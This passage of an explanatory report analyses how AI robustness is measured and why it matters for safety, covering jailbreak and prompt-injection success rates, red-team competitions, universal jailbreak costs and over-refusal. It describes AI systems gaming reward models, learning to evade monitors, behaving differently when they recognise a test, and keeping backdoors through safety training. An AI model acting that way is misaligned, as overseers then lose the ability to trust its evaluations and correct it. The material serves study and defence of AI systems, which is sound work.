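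Real attempts are not independent. Some requests are much harder to get past a model than others. Suppose attempts succeed 67% of the time on one request in ten, and never on the rest. The average is still 6.7% per attempt, but ten attempts at each request now succeed on only about 10% of requests. Attackers also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed than the formula assumes. If the operator closes an account after three attempts, an attacker with a 6.7% chance per attempt has about a 19% chance of succeeding, unless they can open another account.

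Chouldechova and colleagues showed how much the effect of repeated attempts depends on the spread of difficulty across requests. They gave two Llama 2 models 100 harmful requests under 49 settings and collected 49 answers to each request under each setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed around 20% under nearly all the settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose steeply as the settings became more random. When there is little randomness, a request tends to get the same answer every time, so further attempts add little. Increasing the randomness gave a small chance of success to many requests that had practically none, and many of those requests then succeeded at least once in 49 attempts.

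Another experiment repeated each of 160 requests from a large comparison of 17 jailbreaking methods 50 times, unaltered and with high randomness. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The comparison had reported 31% for the same model with one attempt per request, and 88% for the best of the 17 methods. The judges differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of the apparent power of a sophisticated method may come from the number of attempts.

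The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) gives the best-known figure for repeated attempts, which is that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts get past safeguards about half the time. An independent 6.7% chance of success on each attempt would produce this result, but so would attackers achieving half of their goals on the first attempt and never achieving the rest. In the second case, limiting attackers to three attempts would not help.

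More recent tests give the attacker a conversation, a budget or a number of hours instead of ten attempts, so they don't show directly whether the figure has fallen.

### When every attack fails

As with random trials, a test with no successes does not prove that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound:

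*p* ≤ about 3 ÷ *n*

If all 300 attempts at an attack fail, a tester can be 95% confident that its success rate is below 1% per attempt. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

The bound also covers only attacks like those in the test. If the testers drew 300 attacks at random from a collection of published ones, the bound applies to that collection and may not hold for an attack someone newly invents. Adaptive attacks have repeatedly broken published defences that looked strong in their developers' own tests.

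### Who decides that an attack succeeded

A large test produces far too many answers for people to read, so testers usually have a program or another language model judge them. Let *a* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, then,

measured rate = *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

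Chouldechova and colleagues describe two hypothetical models, in which half of the attacks on each succeed and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. For the first model, the judge recognises 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones as successes, which gives a measured success rate of 46%. For the second, it recognises 90% and wrongly counts 30%, which gives 60%. The first model looks considerably safer only because the judge makes different errors on the two models' answers.

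Researchers found a similar problem with Claude 2.1, which had a harmless way of responding that two judges often mistook for compliance. Such errors were rare with other models.

Judging errors matter most when attacks rarely succeed. If the true success rate is 1%, and a judge recognises 90% of real successes but counts 5% of failures as successes, the measured rate is 5.9%. Most of the recorded successes are then mistakes, and people need to check them before anyone concludes that one model is safer than another.

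A high success rate also reveals little about safety if the requests are not clearly harmful. One of the 160 "harmful" requests in the comparison of 17 methods was for tips on using adult dating apps. The same study reported success rates above 80% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities, which OpenAI's rules were supposed to prohibit. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category and judged that answering one would clearly break the rules, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would break no rule.

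These problems affect comparisons far more than they affect the search for faults. For example, one confirmed success is enough to show that a model can reveal a patient's records.

### A competition with 1.8 million attempts

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers from the company Gray Swan AI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and other institutions, describes the largest public test of this kind, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 leading models, without knowing which model they faced. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools, a set of rules and a definition of success. For example, contestants tried to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records and a shopping agent buy a gun for a 14-year-old.

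The contestants shared $171,800 in prizes. An automated system first judged each entry, and experts from the British and American government institutes could review its decision if the contestant appealed. This is better than using an automated judge alone, although contestants had a reason to appeal only when the judge had ruled against them.

About 1.8 million attempts produced more than 62,000 successes, or 3.4%. The headline success rate of 12.7% is higher because it divides successes by user sessions instead of attempts. The table separates indirect attacks, planted in material the agent would read, from direct ones, made in conversation.

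| What the attacker achieved | Indirect attacks | Direct attacks | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent took a forbidden action | 36.8% | 4.2% | 15.9% |
| Agent leaked confidential information | 29.8% | 7.8% | 17.1% |
| Agent produced forbidden content | 15.9% | 4.8% | 8.9% |
| Agent adopted a goal that conflicted with its rules | not tested | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Any of these | 27.1% | 5.7% | 12.7% |

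Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often. The two columns cover different mixes of scenarios, which may explain part of the difference. But the gap is also large within each category that has both figures. This is worrying for users because indirect attacks are the ones a stranger can make against them.

All 22 models broke their rules in every type of scenario they faced. Attacks on the Claude models succeeded least often. OpenAI's o3 entered the competition late, after contestants had already practiced for weeks, which may have made it look more vulnerable than it was.

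The researchers then selected 4,700 of the strongest attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one attempt per scenario, the attacks worked in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, most models failed in nearly every scenario. These rates are much higher than those in the competition because the attacks had already worked once. They are a fair estimate for an attacker who has a collection of proven attacks, but too high for one who starts from nothing.

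Attacks that beat the more robust models usually beat the less robust ones too, and models from the same developer tended to have similar weaknesses. More capable models were only slightly harder to attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using data from human attackers in its agent challenge, found that differences in capability explained about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack. Longer reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet marginally more robust and made a negligible difference to o3-mini.

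### One message or a whole conversation

Many standard tests send a model one message and judge one answer, but a real attacker can read the refusal and try again in the same conversation. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared single messages with longer conversations on 15 closed models for Cisco, a maker of network and security equipment. They sent each model 2,006 single messages, and made 6,986 attacks across 1,456 longer conversations in which the attacker could adapt to the answers. The table shows the success rates for seven of the models.

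| Model | Single message | Conversation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

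GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 look almost equally robust in the single-message test, but in conversations attacks succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.4 as on Claude Opus 4.5. A buyer who saw only the single-message results could easily choose the model that is less robust in conversations. Changing Grok's reasoning setting also halved the attack success rate in conversations, so a rate for "Grok 4.1 Fast" means little unless the tester states the setting.

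Amazon's Nova models resisted attacks better in conversations than in single-message tests. This is odd because an attacker who can send several messages can start with the one that works on its own, so extra messages should not make an attack less likely to succeed. The likely explanation is that the two tests used different requests and attacks. If so, conversation length cannot fully explain the other models' differences either.

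There was an average of 4.8 attacks per conversation, and the published rate is the share of attacks that succeeded. The share of conversations in which at least one attack succeeded could be higher. Small differences between models are also unreliable. For a measured rate *p* over *N* attacks, Conley and Chang use the usual approximation,

margin of error = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *N*)

With about 466 attacks per model, a rate of 11.16% has a margin of error of ±2.9 percentage points. Six of the 15 models had rates between 11.16% and 13.53%, and their order could be due to chance. The true margin is probably wider, since attacks within one conversation are not independent.

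Cisco sells products for securing AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models are weak and that buyers need more testing. Conley and Chang acknowledge that they chose prompts partly because they were difficult, tested models without the filters that a finished product might have, and did not recheck the judgements behind their data. Their main finding is plausible because the gaps are so large, but their exact percentages shouldn't be read as rates of failure in ordinary use.

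### Expert hours and dollars

Testers can measure how much work it takes to defeat a safeguard instead of counting successful attacks. This suits well-defended systems, where nearly every attempt fails until someone finds an attack that works repeatedly. The UK AI Security Institute looks for "universal" jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests to one model. By the time of its trends report, it had found one in every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

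The institute tested two models, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, for help with biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, to defeat the second's. In 2026 the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on harmful cyber requests and developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot, probably in the same test.

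These three times do not form a trend, because the last one concerns different requests. A model can resist attacks well in one area and poorly in another. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the head of the institute's attack team, describes a model that took about five hours to defeat on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about five hours. He attributes the improvements mainly to what companies spend on defences, and much less to models becoming more capable.

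Time is, as Davies says, "a pretty rough metric". It depends on the experts' skill and tools, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. It also depends on luck. If the chance of finding an attack were the same in every hour, a search that takes seven hours on average would still end within the first hour about 13% of the time, and would last more than 14 hours about as often. One search per model is therefore weak evidence for comparing models.

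The first of the two models was also vulnerable to an attack that was already public, while the second required a new one. The 40-fold increase therefore compares the time needed to use a known attack with the time needed to invent one. Once invented, an attack may take minutes to reuse. Seven hours of expert work is a serious obstacle for a lone amateur, but hardly one for a group that can hire an expert, or for anyone if the expert publishes the attack.

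Cost in money is easier to compare when a machine does the searching. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 guided by experts, and tried them on four models. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the organisation's press release, gives these results:

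| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | above $14,200 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own post, describes the cost limit for the last two models as an estimate. If the limit is the cost of a search that found nothing, the 3 ÷ *n* rule applies. The success rate could then be as high as three divided by the number of attacks tried, so a universal jailbreak might cost a third of the limit on average, or about $4,700. This would still be 17 times the cost for Gemini and about 80 times the cost for Grok, so the large gap between the models is real for these techniques.

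FAR.AI used known techniques and presents its test as a minimum that every leading model should pass, so the result does not show that an expert would need $14,200 to defeat Claude Fable 5. The UK institute, by contrast, had to develop a new technique to defeat the stronger of its two models.

Developers also measure the effort they put into attacking their own models. OpenAI reports that its automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used computing equal to more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100, a widely used AI chip. This figure measures how hard OpenAI looked. Judging how hard the model is to defeat would also require a count of what the search found and what remained after the repairs.

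Evaluators also have to weigh effort against what the attacker gains. A jailbreak that takes ten minutes and produces swear words matters less than one that takes a week and produces working malware. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has published a first framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. Common ratings could make different developers' results easier to compare.

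### Refusing harmless requests

A developer can lower the attack success rate by making a model refuse more, including requests that harm nobody. A model that declined to give tips on dating apps would have scored better in the comparison of 17 jailbreaking methods, although it would have been less useful and no safer. Testers therefore need a second figure:

over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ harmless requests made

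Suppose a filter gives each request a danger score and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the share of attacks it stops from 70% to 95%, and the share of harmless requests it blocks from 0.1% to 2%. The attack success rate falls from 30% to 5%, but the filter is no better at distinguishing attacks from harmless requests. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, the number wrongly refused rises from 1,000 to 20,000. That increase may be justified to prevent help with a biological weapon, but not to prevent rude jokes.

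Two safeguards are easiest to compare at the same over-refusal rate. If both refuse 0.5% of harmless requests, the one that lets fewer attacks through is better. If one lets through fewer attacks but refuses more harmless requests, the choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

The choice of harmless requests affects the result as much as the choice of attacks. Nearly any model will answer a request for a soup recipe, so a test built from everyday messages will show very few wrong refusals. A pharmacist who asks which dose of a medicine is fatal is much more likely to be wrongly refused. Testers should report results for these borderline requests separately, since an average over all users would hide the refusals.

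The UK AI Security Institute suggests that it may be easier to defend against types of misuse that have few legitimate counterparts. In computer security, a program's owner and a thief may use the same words to ask a model to find the program's flaws. A model may therefore achieve a low attack success rate by refusing many defenders who need the same help.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these measurements rely on a model behaving in tests as it does in use. It may behave differently if it responds to signs that it is being tested, such as invented company names, oddly tidy files or requests that resemble well-known test questions. The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 security test inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, so at least some models can act on such signs.

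Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and with 10% when it doesn't, and that it recognises 60% of the test requests. The measured rate is

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%

If the model mistakes none of the real requests for tests, the rate in use is 10%, almost twice as high. More test requests would not help, because they would carry the same signs.

The error can also go the other way. An agent that recognises a simulated shop might complete a forbidden purchase because no real gun is being sold, and the test would then make the agent look less safe than it is. A real jailbreak attempt may also look just like a test one, in which case the model would refuse both and the measured rate would be about right. Recognition probably threatens the validity of agent tests most, because it is hard to make a simulated office or hospital convincing in every detail.

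Testers can check whether a model responds to signs that it is being tested by running the same scenario once with obvious placeholders and once with realistic names and files, then comparing the success rates. A clear difference shows that the model responds to the signs. If there is no difference, the model may still have recognised both versions as tests, so testers can also usefully compare the results with records of how the model behaves in real use, where privacy rules allow it.

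## Why robustness failures are said to be safety failures

Attackers can still make most AI systems fail, but this alone does not make robustness a safety matter, since a photo album that mislabels a dog harms nobody. The claim that it is one has been around for years. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) already described such inputs as "a concrete problem in AI safety" that researchers could address in the short term. In its present form the argument also covers language models and agents, and its first half has four premises:

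1. Deployed systems keep failing on inputs that someone can reach.
2. Some of these failures cause serious harm.
3. Many safeguards are themselves trained models and share the weakness.
4. Evaluation can reveal the weakness in time to change a decision.

### Premise 1: deployed systems keep failing

Broad evidence supports this premise. All 22 models in the 2025 agent competition broke their rules, and by the time of its trends report the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. FAR.AI's researchers wrote in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that, to their knowledge, no machine-learning system solving a non-trivial problem had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. They concede that most software has flaws too. But few attackers can find a serious one in a major operating system, whereas exploiting machine-learning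 systems was often "alarmingly easy".

That last point is slightly out of date, because FAR.AI's own search in 2026 found no universal jailbreak for two of the four models it attacked. But the premise requires only that people with a motive can still find inputs that work, even if not every attack is easy.

The main objection is that the problem will disappear as models become more capable. A model that mistakes a stop sign with stickers on it for a speed limit sign understands very little about roads, and a better model should not make that mistake. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) lists a bolder version among the arguments it sets out to test, that any AI fooled by tiny changes to an image would not deserve to be called superintelligent.

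### Do more capable models become robust by themselves?

Ren and colleagues took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve general tests, such as school mathematics and medical questions, and combined them into one figure for each model:

capability score = sum over the tests of weight × (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation

They chose the weights so that this single figure captured as much of the variation between models as possible, about 71%. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each robustness test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, −100% the reverse order and 0% no relation. For comparison, results on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance tests, correlate at 81.5%. For image classifiers, Ren and colleagues used 63 adversarially trained models and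 measured capability by ordinary accuracy on ImageNet.

| Test | What makes it difficult | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Questions built to fool older language models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Typing errors, swapped words, paraphrases and similar changes | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Word changes from stronger attacks on newer models | 45.8% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Prompts people wrote to get round refusals | −31.4% |
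| TAP | Jailbreaks written by another language model | −42.8% |
| GCG | Jailbreaks found by following the gradient | −28.4% |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that confuse classifiers | 97.9% |
| PGD on ImageNet | Tiny changes found by projected gradient descent | −41.8% |

More capable models did better on the older language tests, but this has little to do with resisting the attacks. AdvGLUE distorts questions from an existing test, and scores on the undistorted questions correlate with capability at 61.7%, almost the same as scores on the distorted ones. A developer could therefore train a larger model, report a higher AdvGLUE score and claim progress on security without having worked on it. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

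More capable models did slightly worse on jailbreaks. The negative correlations are weak evidence that capability reduces robustness, because among 26 models chance alone produces a correlation beyond 39% in either direction about one time in 20, and two of the three jailbreak results are weaker than that. Developers also put different amounts of work into refusal training, and a few capable models with weak training would be enough to make the correlation negative. Still, if greater capability made models more robust, the correlations should be clearly positive, and they are not.

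Ren and colleagues suggest that fixed tests may track capability more closely than attacks that adapt to the model. This cannot fully explain the difference, because they also used jailbreaks prepared in advance on other models. A likelier reason is that ANLI questions have right answers, and a better model is more likely to find them. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to do something it is meant to refuse, and being better at answering questions does not make a model better at refusing such requests.

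Comparing models from different developers makes it hard to separate the effect of capability from that of training. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) compared models of different sizes within the Pythia family (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and within the Qwen2.5 family (0.5 to 14 billion). They mostly trained the models as classifiers, for example to recognise spam, and attacked them by adding a short string of tokens to the text. They counted only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, so that a weak model's ordinary mistakes would not be counted as robustness failures.

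Larger models were sometimes more robust. When models classified film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, the attack worked almost every time on the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time on the largest. But a spam classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and size made no difference in a task that compared the lengths of two words. Size helped most clearly when Qwen2.5 chat models had to refuse harmful requests, with each larger model resisting better than the one before. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training.

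Adversarial training does seem to work better on larger models. Five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same level, but more computation. They also resisted the attack better when the attacker's string was moved from the end of the text to 90% of the way through. No model reliably resisted the attack when the string came at the beginning.

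Howe and colleagues then asked who gains when both sides spend more. For a given model and a fixed attack success rate, their results roughly follow

attack computing needed = constant × (defence computing)ˢ

with *s* below 1 at every size they studied. If *s* were 0.5, a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. However, attacks on larger models needed more computing for the same amount of defence. If that trend continued, attacking would eventually cost more than defending.

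Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the Pythia data and found that the computing needed to bring attack success below 10% grows as model size to the power 0.60. A model ten times as large would need about four times as much defensive computing (95% interval 2.6 to 6 times). Pretraining the larger Pythia model takes about ten times as much computing, so defensive computing shrinks relative to pretraining. This favours defenders, but the result concerns simple classifiers and a fixed test, and real attackers can also use more computing. Canale makes no claim about today's leading models.

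Canale also surveyed earlier studies of jailbreaks and found no consistent relation between a model's size and its resistance. In one study, models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. Another found no relation with size between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and in a third, larger models could be jailbroken with fewer examples of bad behaviour in the prompt. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures how much computation an attack needs, likewise found that the benefits of size in Qwen2.5 models depended on the type of attack.

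More capable systems therefore avoid many ordinary errors and can benefit more from defensive training, but someone still has to do that training. The UK institute found a weak relation between capability and robustness, which fits this, as does Davies's view that recent improvements came mainly from spending on defences. Much of the evidence comes from FAR.AI, whose researchers worked on both the Go attacks and the scaling experiments, so it helps that the institute reached a similar result with different methods.

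Nobody knows whether the weakness is permanent. In 2023, researchers at FAR.AI gave their personal guesses. They put a 20% chance on a solution before "transformative" AI, meaning AI that much of the world economy would depend on, a 45% chance on a solution afterwards, and a 35% chance on no solution ever. By a solution they meant only that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. They mention cryptography as a hopeful precedent, since codebreakers kept defeating new ciphers for decades until some modern ones held.

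### Premise 2: some failures cause serious harm

A weakness has to combine with other things before anyone gets hurt. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide to analysing catastrophic risks from AI, use a formula from general risk analysis:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The multiplication signs mean only that the three interact. For an email agent, the hazard might be a stranger who wants a confidential contract, the exposure is the agent's access to that contract, and the vulnerability is its readiness to follow planted instructions. Greater robustness lowers only the vulnerability. A more capable agent with wider access can be more dangerous even if it is harder to fool. If attacks succeed half as often but each success does three times the damage, the expected harm rises by 50%.

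There are good reasons to doubt that robustness failures are safety failures. A vandal who wants cars to miss a stop sign can pull it down instead of designing a sticker to fool their software. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2023) expects most attackers to get into machine-learning systems through insecure software, and warns that complex mathematical attacks mainly make good academic papers. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk published by FAR.AI, similarly concedes that nobody is going to use a famous attack, which made a classifier label a cat as guacamole, on real cats. But the attack shows how easily machine-learning models can fail in settings that do matter.

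The objection is strongest against the small image changes that researchers have studied most. A rational attacker takes the cheapest route, so the cost of an attack is

cost to the attacker = the smaller of (cost of fooling the model, cost of the best alternative)

If fooling a camera costs $5,000 and removing a sign costs $50, making the camera harder to fool does not protect anyone from an attacker who can remove the sign. With AI agents, fooling the system is often the cheaper attack. To get the contract without fooling Maria's agent, a stranger would have to steal her password or find a flaw in the email software, whereas planting an instruction takes only an email. The attacker can also send the same text to thousands of people without going near them. Defending the agent is therefore worthwhile until fooling it costs as much as stealing the password. Beyond that point, further improvements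 have to make both attacks harder.

Agents also blur Schneier's distinction between attacks on models and attacks on software. The attack at Cline likely began with a prompt injection, but later steps exploited ordinary security mistakes. Either better software security or a model that ignored the injection would have stopped it.

A second objection is that a jailbroken chatbot only repeats what a library or search engine would provide. The harm from a jailbreak is therefore the difference between what the user can do with the model's help and what they could do without it, which for many harmful requests is close to zero. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) accepts this logic and proposes testing first whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and adding protections against misuse only if it does.

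The second objection weakens as models improve. Ren and colleagues found that models' capability scores have a correlation of more than 80% with their scores on proxy tests of knowledge about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The objection is weaker still for agents, because they can carry out tasks as well as explain them. A library can't give a thief access to Maria's inbox, and a thief who knows in principle how to search a program for flaws may still lack the skill or the months of labour that a capable agent could provide.

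Less actual damage has been recorded than the argument might suggest. Cline reported no access to user data, and the register entry for EchoLeak lists no known exploitation. FAR.AI's researchers wrote in 2023 that people were mostly not losing large sums to AI vulnerabilities, and they did not expect attacks on AI systems to cause a catastrophe directly. The premise is well supported for limited harm such as data leaks and unwanted software, but for severe harm it rests on what models can do in tests and on the access people are likely to give them.

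### Premise 3: many safeguards share the weakness

Developers use trained models to filter prompts, monitor agents and judge answers. An attacker can try to fool any of these models, and the classifiers that Howe and colleagues attacked resemble prompt filters. The argument's third premise also covers a less obvious attacker, the training process itself.

Training on human feedback usually begins with people comparing a model's answers. Developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. They then adjust the main model so that its answers receive higher scores from the reward model. This saves a great deal of human labour, but it means that the main model learns to satisfy an imperfect judge. For an answer *y* with a real quality *v*(*y*), and an error *e*(*y*) by the reward model,

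score(*y*) = *v*(*y*) + *e*(*y*)

Training pushes a model's score up whether the gain comes from better answers or from errors in the scoring. Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 possible answers out of ten. It scores 999 of them correctly, none higher than eight, but gives ten to a worthless one. A check on random answers would find it right 99.9% of the time, but a main model trained long enough to get the highest score would settle on the worthless answer. An attacker looking for the one harmful change to an image is carrying out the same kind of search. Neither search requires malice, and in training the "attacker" may be just a simple procedure for adjusting parameters.

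Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that learned proxies for human values will have to withstand powerful optimisers, and monitors will have to withstand adversaries. Tests that make only small changes to inputs are a poor guide to this robustness, because a training process can produce any answer, including one a person would immediately find strange.

FAR.AI's researchers give some evidence that this happens. Reward models for language have given high scores to gibberish, and in one experiment with human feedback a system learned to look as if it was grasping an object when it was not. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* they rate how likely a main system is to exploit its "helper", the AI used to train or check it. The ratings are their own judgements:

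| How developers use the helper | Main system's ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward model scores the main system's answers | Medium | High | High |
| AI systems help people judge work that is too hard to judge alone, for instance by debating it | Medium | High | High |
| The main system imitates examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| An imitating model improves by consulting copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
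| A tool only tests or inspects the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The incentive is strongest where the helper's verdict is used directly in training. This is also why Shah and colleagues hesitate to train a model on the output of a monitor for bad behaviour. Suppose a monitor can detect nine out of ten ways of cheating on a task. If developers penalise whatever it detects, the model may stop cheating, or it may learn to cheat in the tenth way. In both cases the monitor detects no cheating, so the developers can no longer use it to tell which has happened.

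Developers already limit the problem by penalising the main model for moving far from its original behaviour:

training goal = average score − *β* × average of log[*P*(answer, new model) ÷ *P*(answer, original model)]

The second average is taken over the new model's answers, and it grows as the new model gives more answers that the original model would rarely have given, such as gibberish. A larger *β* therefore protects the reward model better, but also leaves the main model less room to improve.

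A reward model may not need to withstand every possible input. It only has to be accurate about the answers the main model is currently giving, and if people keep checking those answers, they can correct the reward model whenever the main model exploits an error in it. Gibberish answers are easy to spot and do little damage, so developers have a strong commercial reason to fix them early. On this view, poor robustness makes training slower and more expensive but not dangerous.

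This is a good reply as long as people can recognise a bad answer. FAR.AI's researchers accept that ongoing correction helps, but fear that a main system could exploit its helper faster than people can respond, or learn to fool them too. Both dangers grow when the work is too hard for people to check, which is when developers most want an AI judge. There is little direct evidence about how often this would lead to dangerous behaviour rather than just bad answers.

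Even if the premise is right, making every helper robust may not be the best response. FAR.AI's researchers were more hopeful about training methods that tolerate weak helpers. Developers could separate the checking tools from the main system so that it cannot practise against them, or combine checks of very different kinds. They could also return the main system to an earlier version whenever they correct the reward model, then resume training. The reward model would still make mistakes, but these would do no lasting harm unless the same exploit worked again. The premise applies to many safeguards but not all, because permission gates in ordinary software do not share the helpers' weakness.

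### When a weakness is useful

People might one day need to stop a misbehaving AI system, and its weaknesses could help them. For example, if a system had secretly broken into a server, testers might use a jailbreak to get it to reveal the break-in. A perfectly robust system with bad goals, such as a cleaning robot that hides dirt under the carpet, would be harder to investigate and stop.

*Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) makes a related political argument, with facial recognition as its main case. Attacks on such systems can serve good ends, and defences against those attacks can help suppress dissent and limit investigation of the systems. For instance, a protester who can confuse a camera keeps some privacy, and a researcher who can work out whether a particular photograph was in the training data may discover that a company used people's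 pictures without permission.

A weakness in an AI system is an unreliable way to control it, because anyone who finds the weakness can use it. The jailbreak that makes a system confess might also let a criminal direct it. A system that can retrain itself might remove the weakness, possibly just when people need it. Operators who want to be able to stop a system would do better to keep control of its permissions and the computers it runs on. Investigators can get legal access to a system, but this is little use to a protester whose own government runs the cameras.

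The argument shows that robustness is not always desirable. FAR.AI's researchers worry much more about weaknesses in the helpers than in a well-behaved main system, and a monitor's weakness offers people hardly any of these benefits. It makes sense to demand robust monitors and refusals but to be more cautious about making a system's pursuit of its own goals impossible to interrupt.

### Premise 4: evaluation can help in time

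Tests sometimes lead to repairs. For example, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the UK institute found a universal jailbreak. But a warning helps only if somebody acts on it, and Cline did nothing for more than five weeks after receiving a private warning.

Shah and colleagues explain how a test could support a decision to release a model. The developer writes a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. The developer may argue that the model is unable to cause severe harm, or that its safeguards held when a "red team", a group playing the attackers, tried to defeat them. Real attackers may put in far more effort than the red team, so they propose giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or weaker filter settings. They also want the red team to be independent of the people who built the safeguards, because otherwise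 it may share the builders' blind spots. They admit that researchers can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability but cannot yet use this to estimate overall risk well.

The danger is that developers will wrongly believe a system is safe. *Arguments for Robustness in AI Alignment*, a short online list, points out that people have found jailbreaks that no automated search had discovered, so researchers may not know how to test whether a language model is robust. Canale describes backdoors planted in Qwen2.5 models of five sizes. When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 training examples were enough to remove the backdoor, but safety training without that knowledge left it in place at four of the five sizes. A developer who did not know the trigger could easily believe that the training had worked. Howe and colleagues add that resisting today's best attacks does not guarantee safety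 later, when attackers can run their searches for longer.

A weak test can be worse than none if people trust its result. Let *d* be the chance that the test finds a serious weakness when there is one, and let *m* be the factor by which passing the test increases the possible harm, for instance because customers then give the agent access to their bank accounts. If the developer repairs everything the test finds, then

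expected harm with the test ÷ expected harm without it = *m* × (1 − *d*)

If passing a test leads people to take extra risks that triple the possible harm, the test has to find more than two thirds of serious weaknesses to reduce expected harm. A test that finds half of them raises expected harm by 50%. If nobody takes extra risks because of the result, even a poor test does some good. In practice *d*, the share of serious weaknesses the test finds, is unknown, and the history of broken defences suggests that developers tend to overestimate it.

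Safetywashing adds to the danger, since a test that mostly measures capability can have a *d* close to zero for jailbreaks and still yield impressive scores. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting how strongly each new safety test correlates with capability. A low correlation does not make a test good, as they acknowledge, but if the correlation is high, readers may learn little about security from a better score.

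These problems arise when a system passes a test. A confirmed attack is good evidence however weak the rest of the test was, and it can justify a delay, a repair or narrower permissions. Premise 4 is therefore a sound basis for deciding to hold a system back, but a much weaker one for deciding to trust it, especially if it is an open-weight model, which developers cannot withdraw after release.

### What survives

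The first, second and fourth premises are enough to make robustness a safety matter for systems that an attacker can reach, that have access or abilities worth exploiting, and whose developers can still change course. Many agents meet this description. The third premise is not needed for this conclusion, but it widens what needs testing. A developer who relies on a trained filter, judge or monitor has to attack that component as well as the main model, and the test should include the pressure that training puts on the component.

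## Why robustness is said to be a global matter

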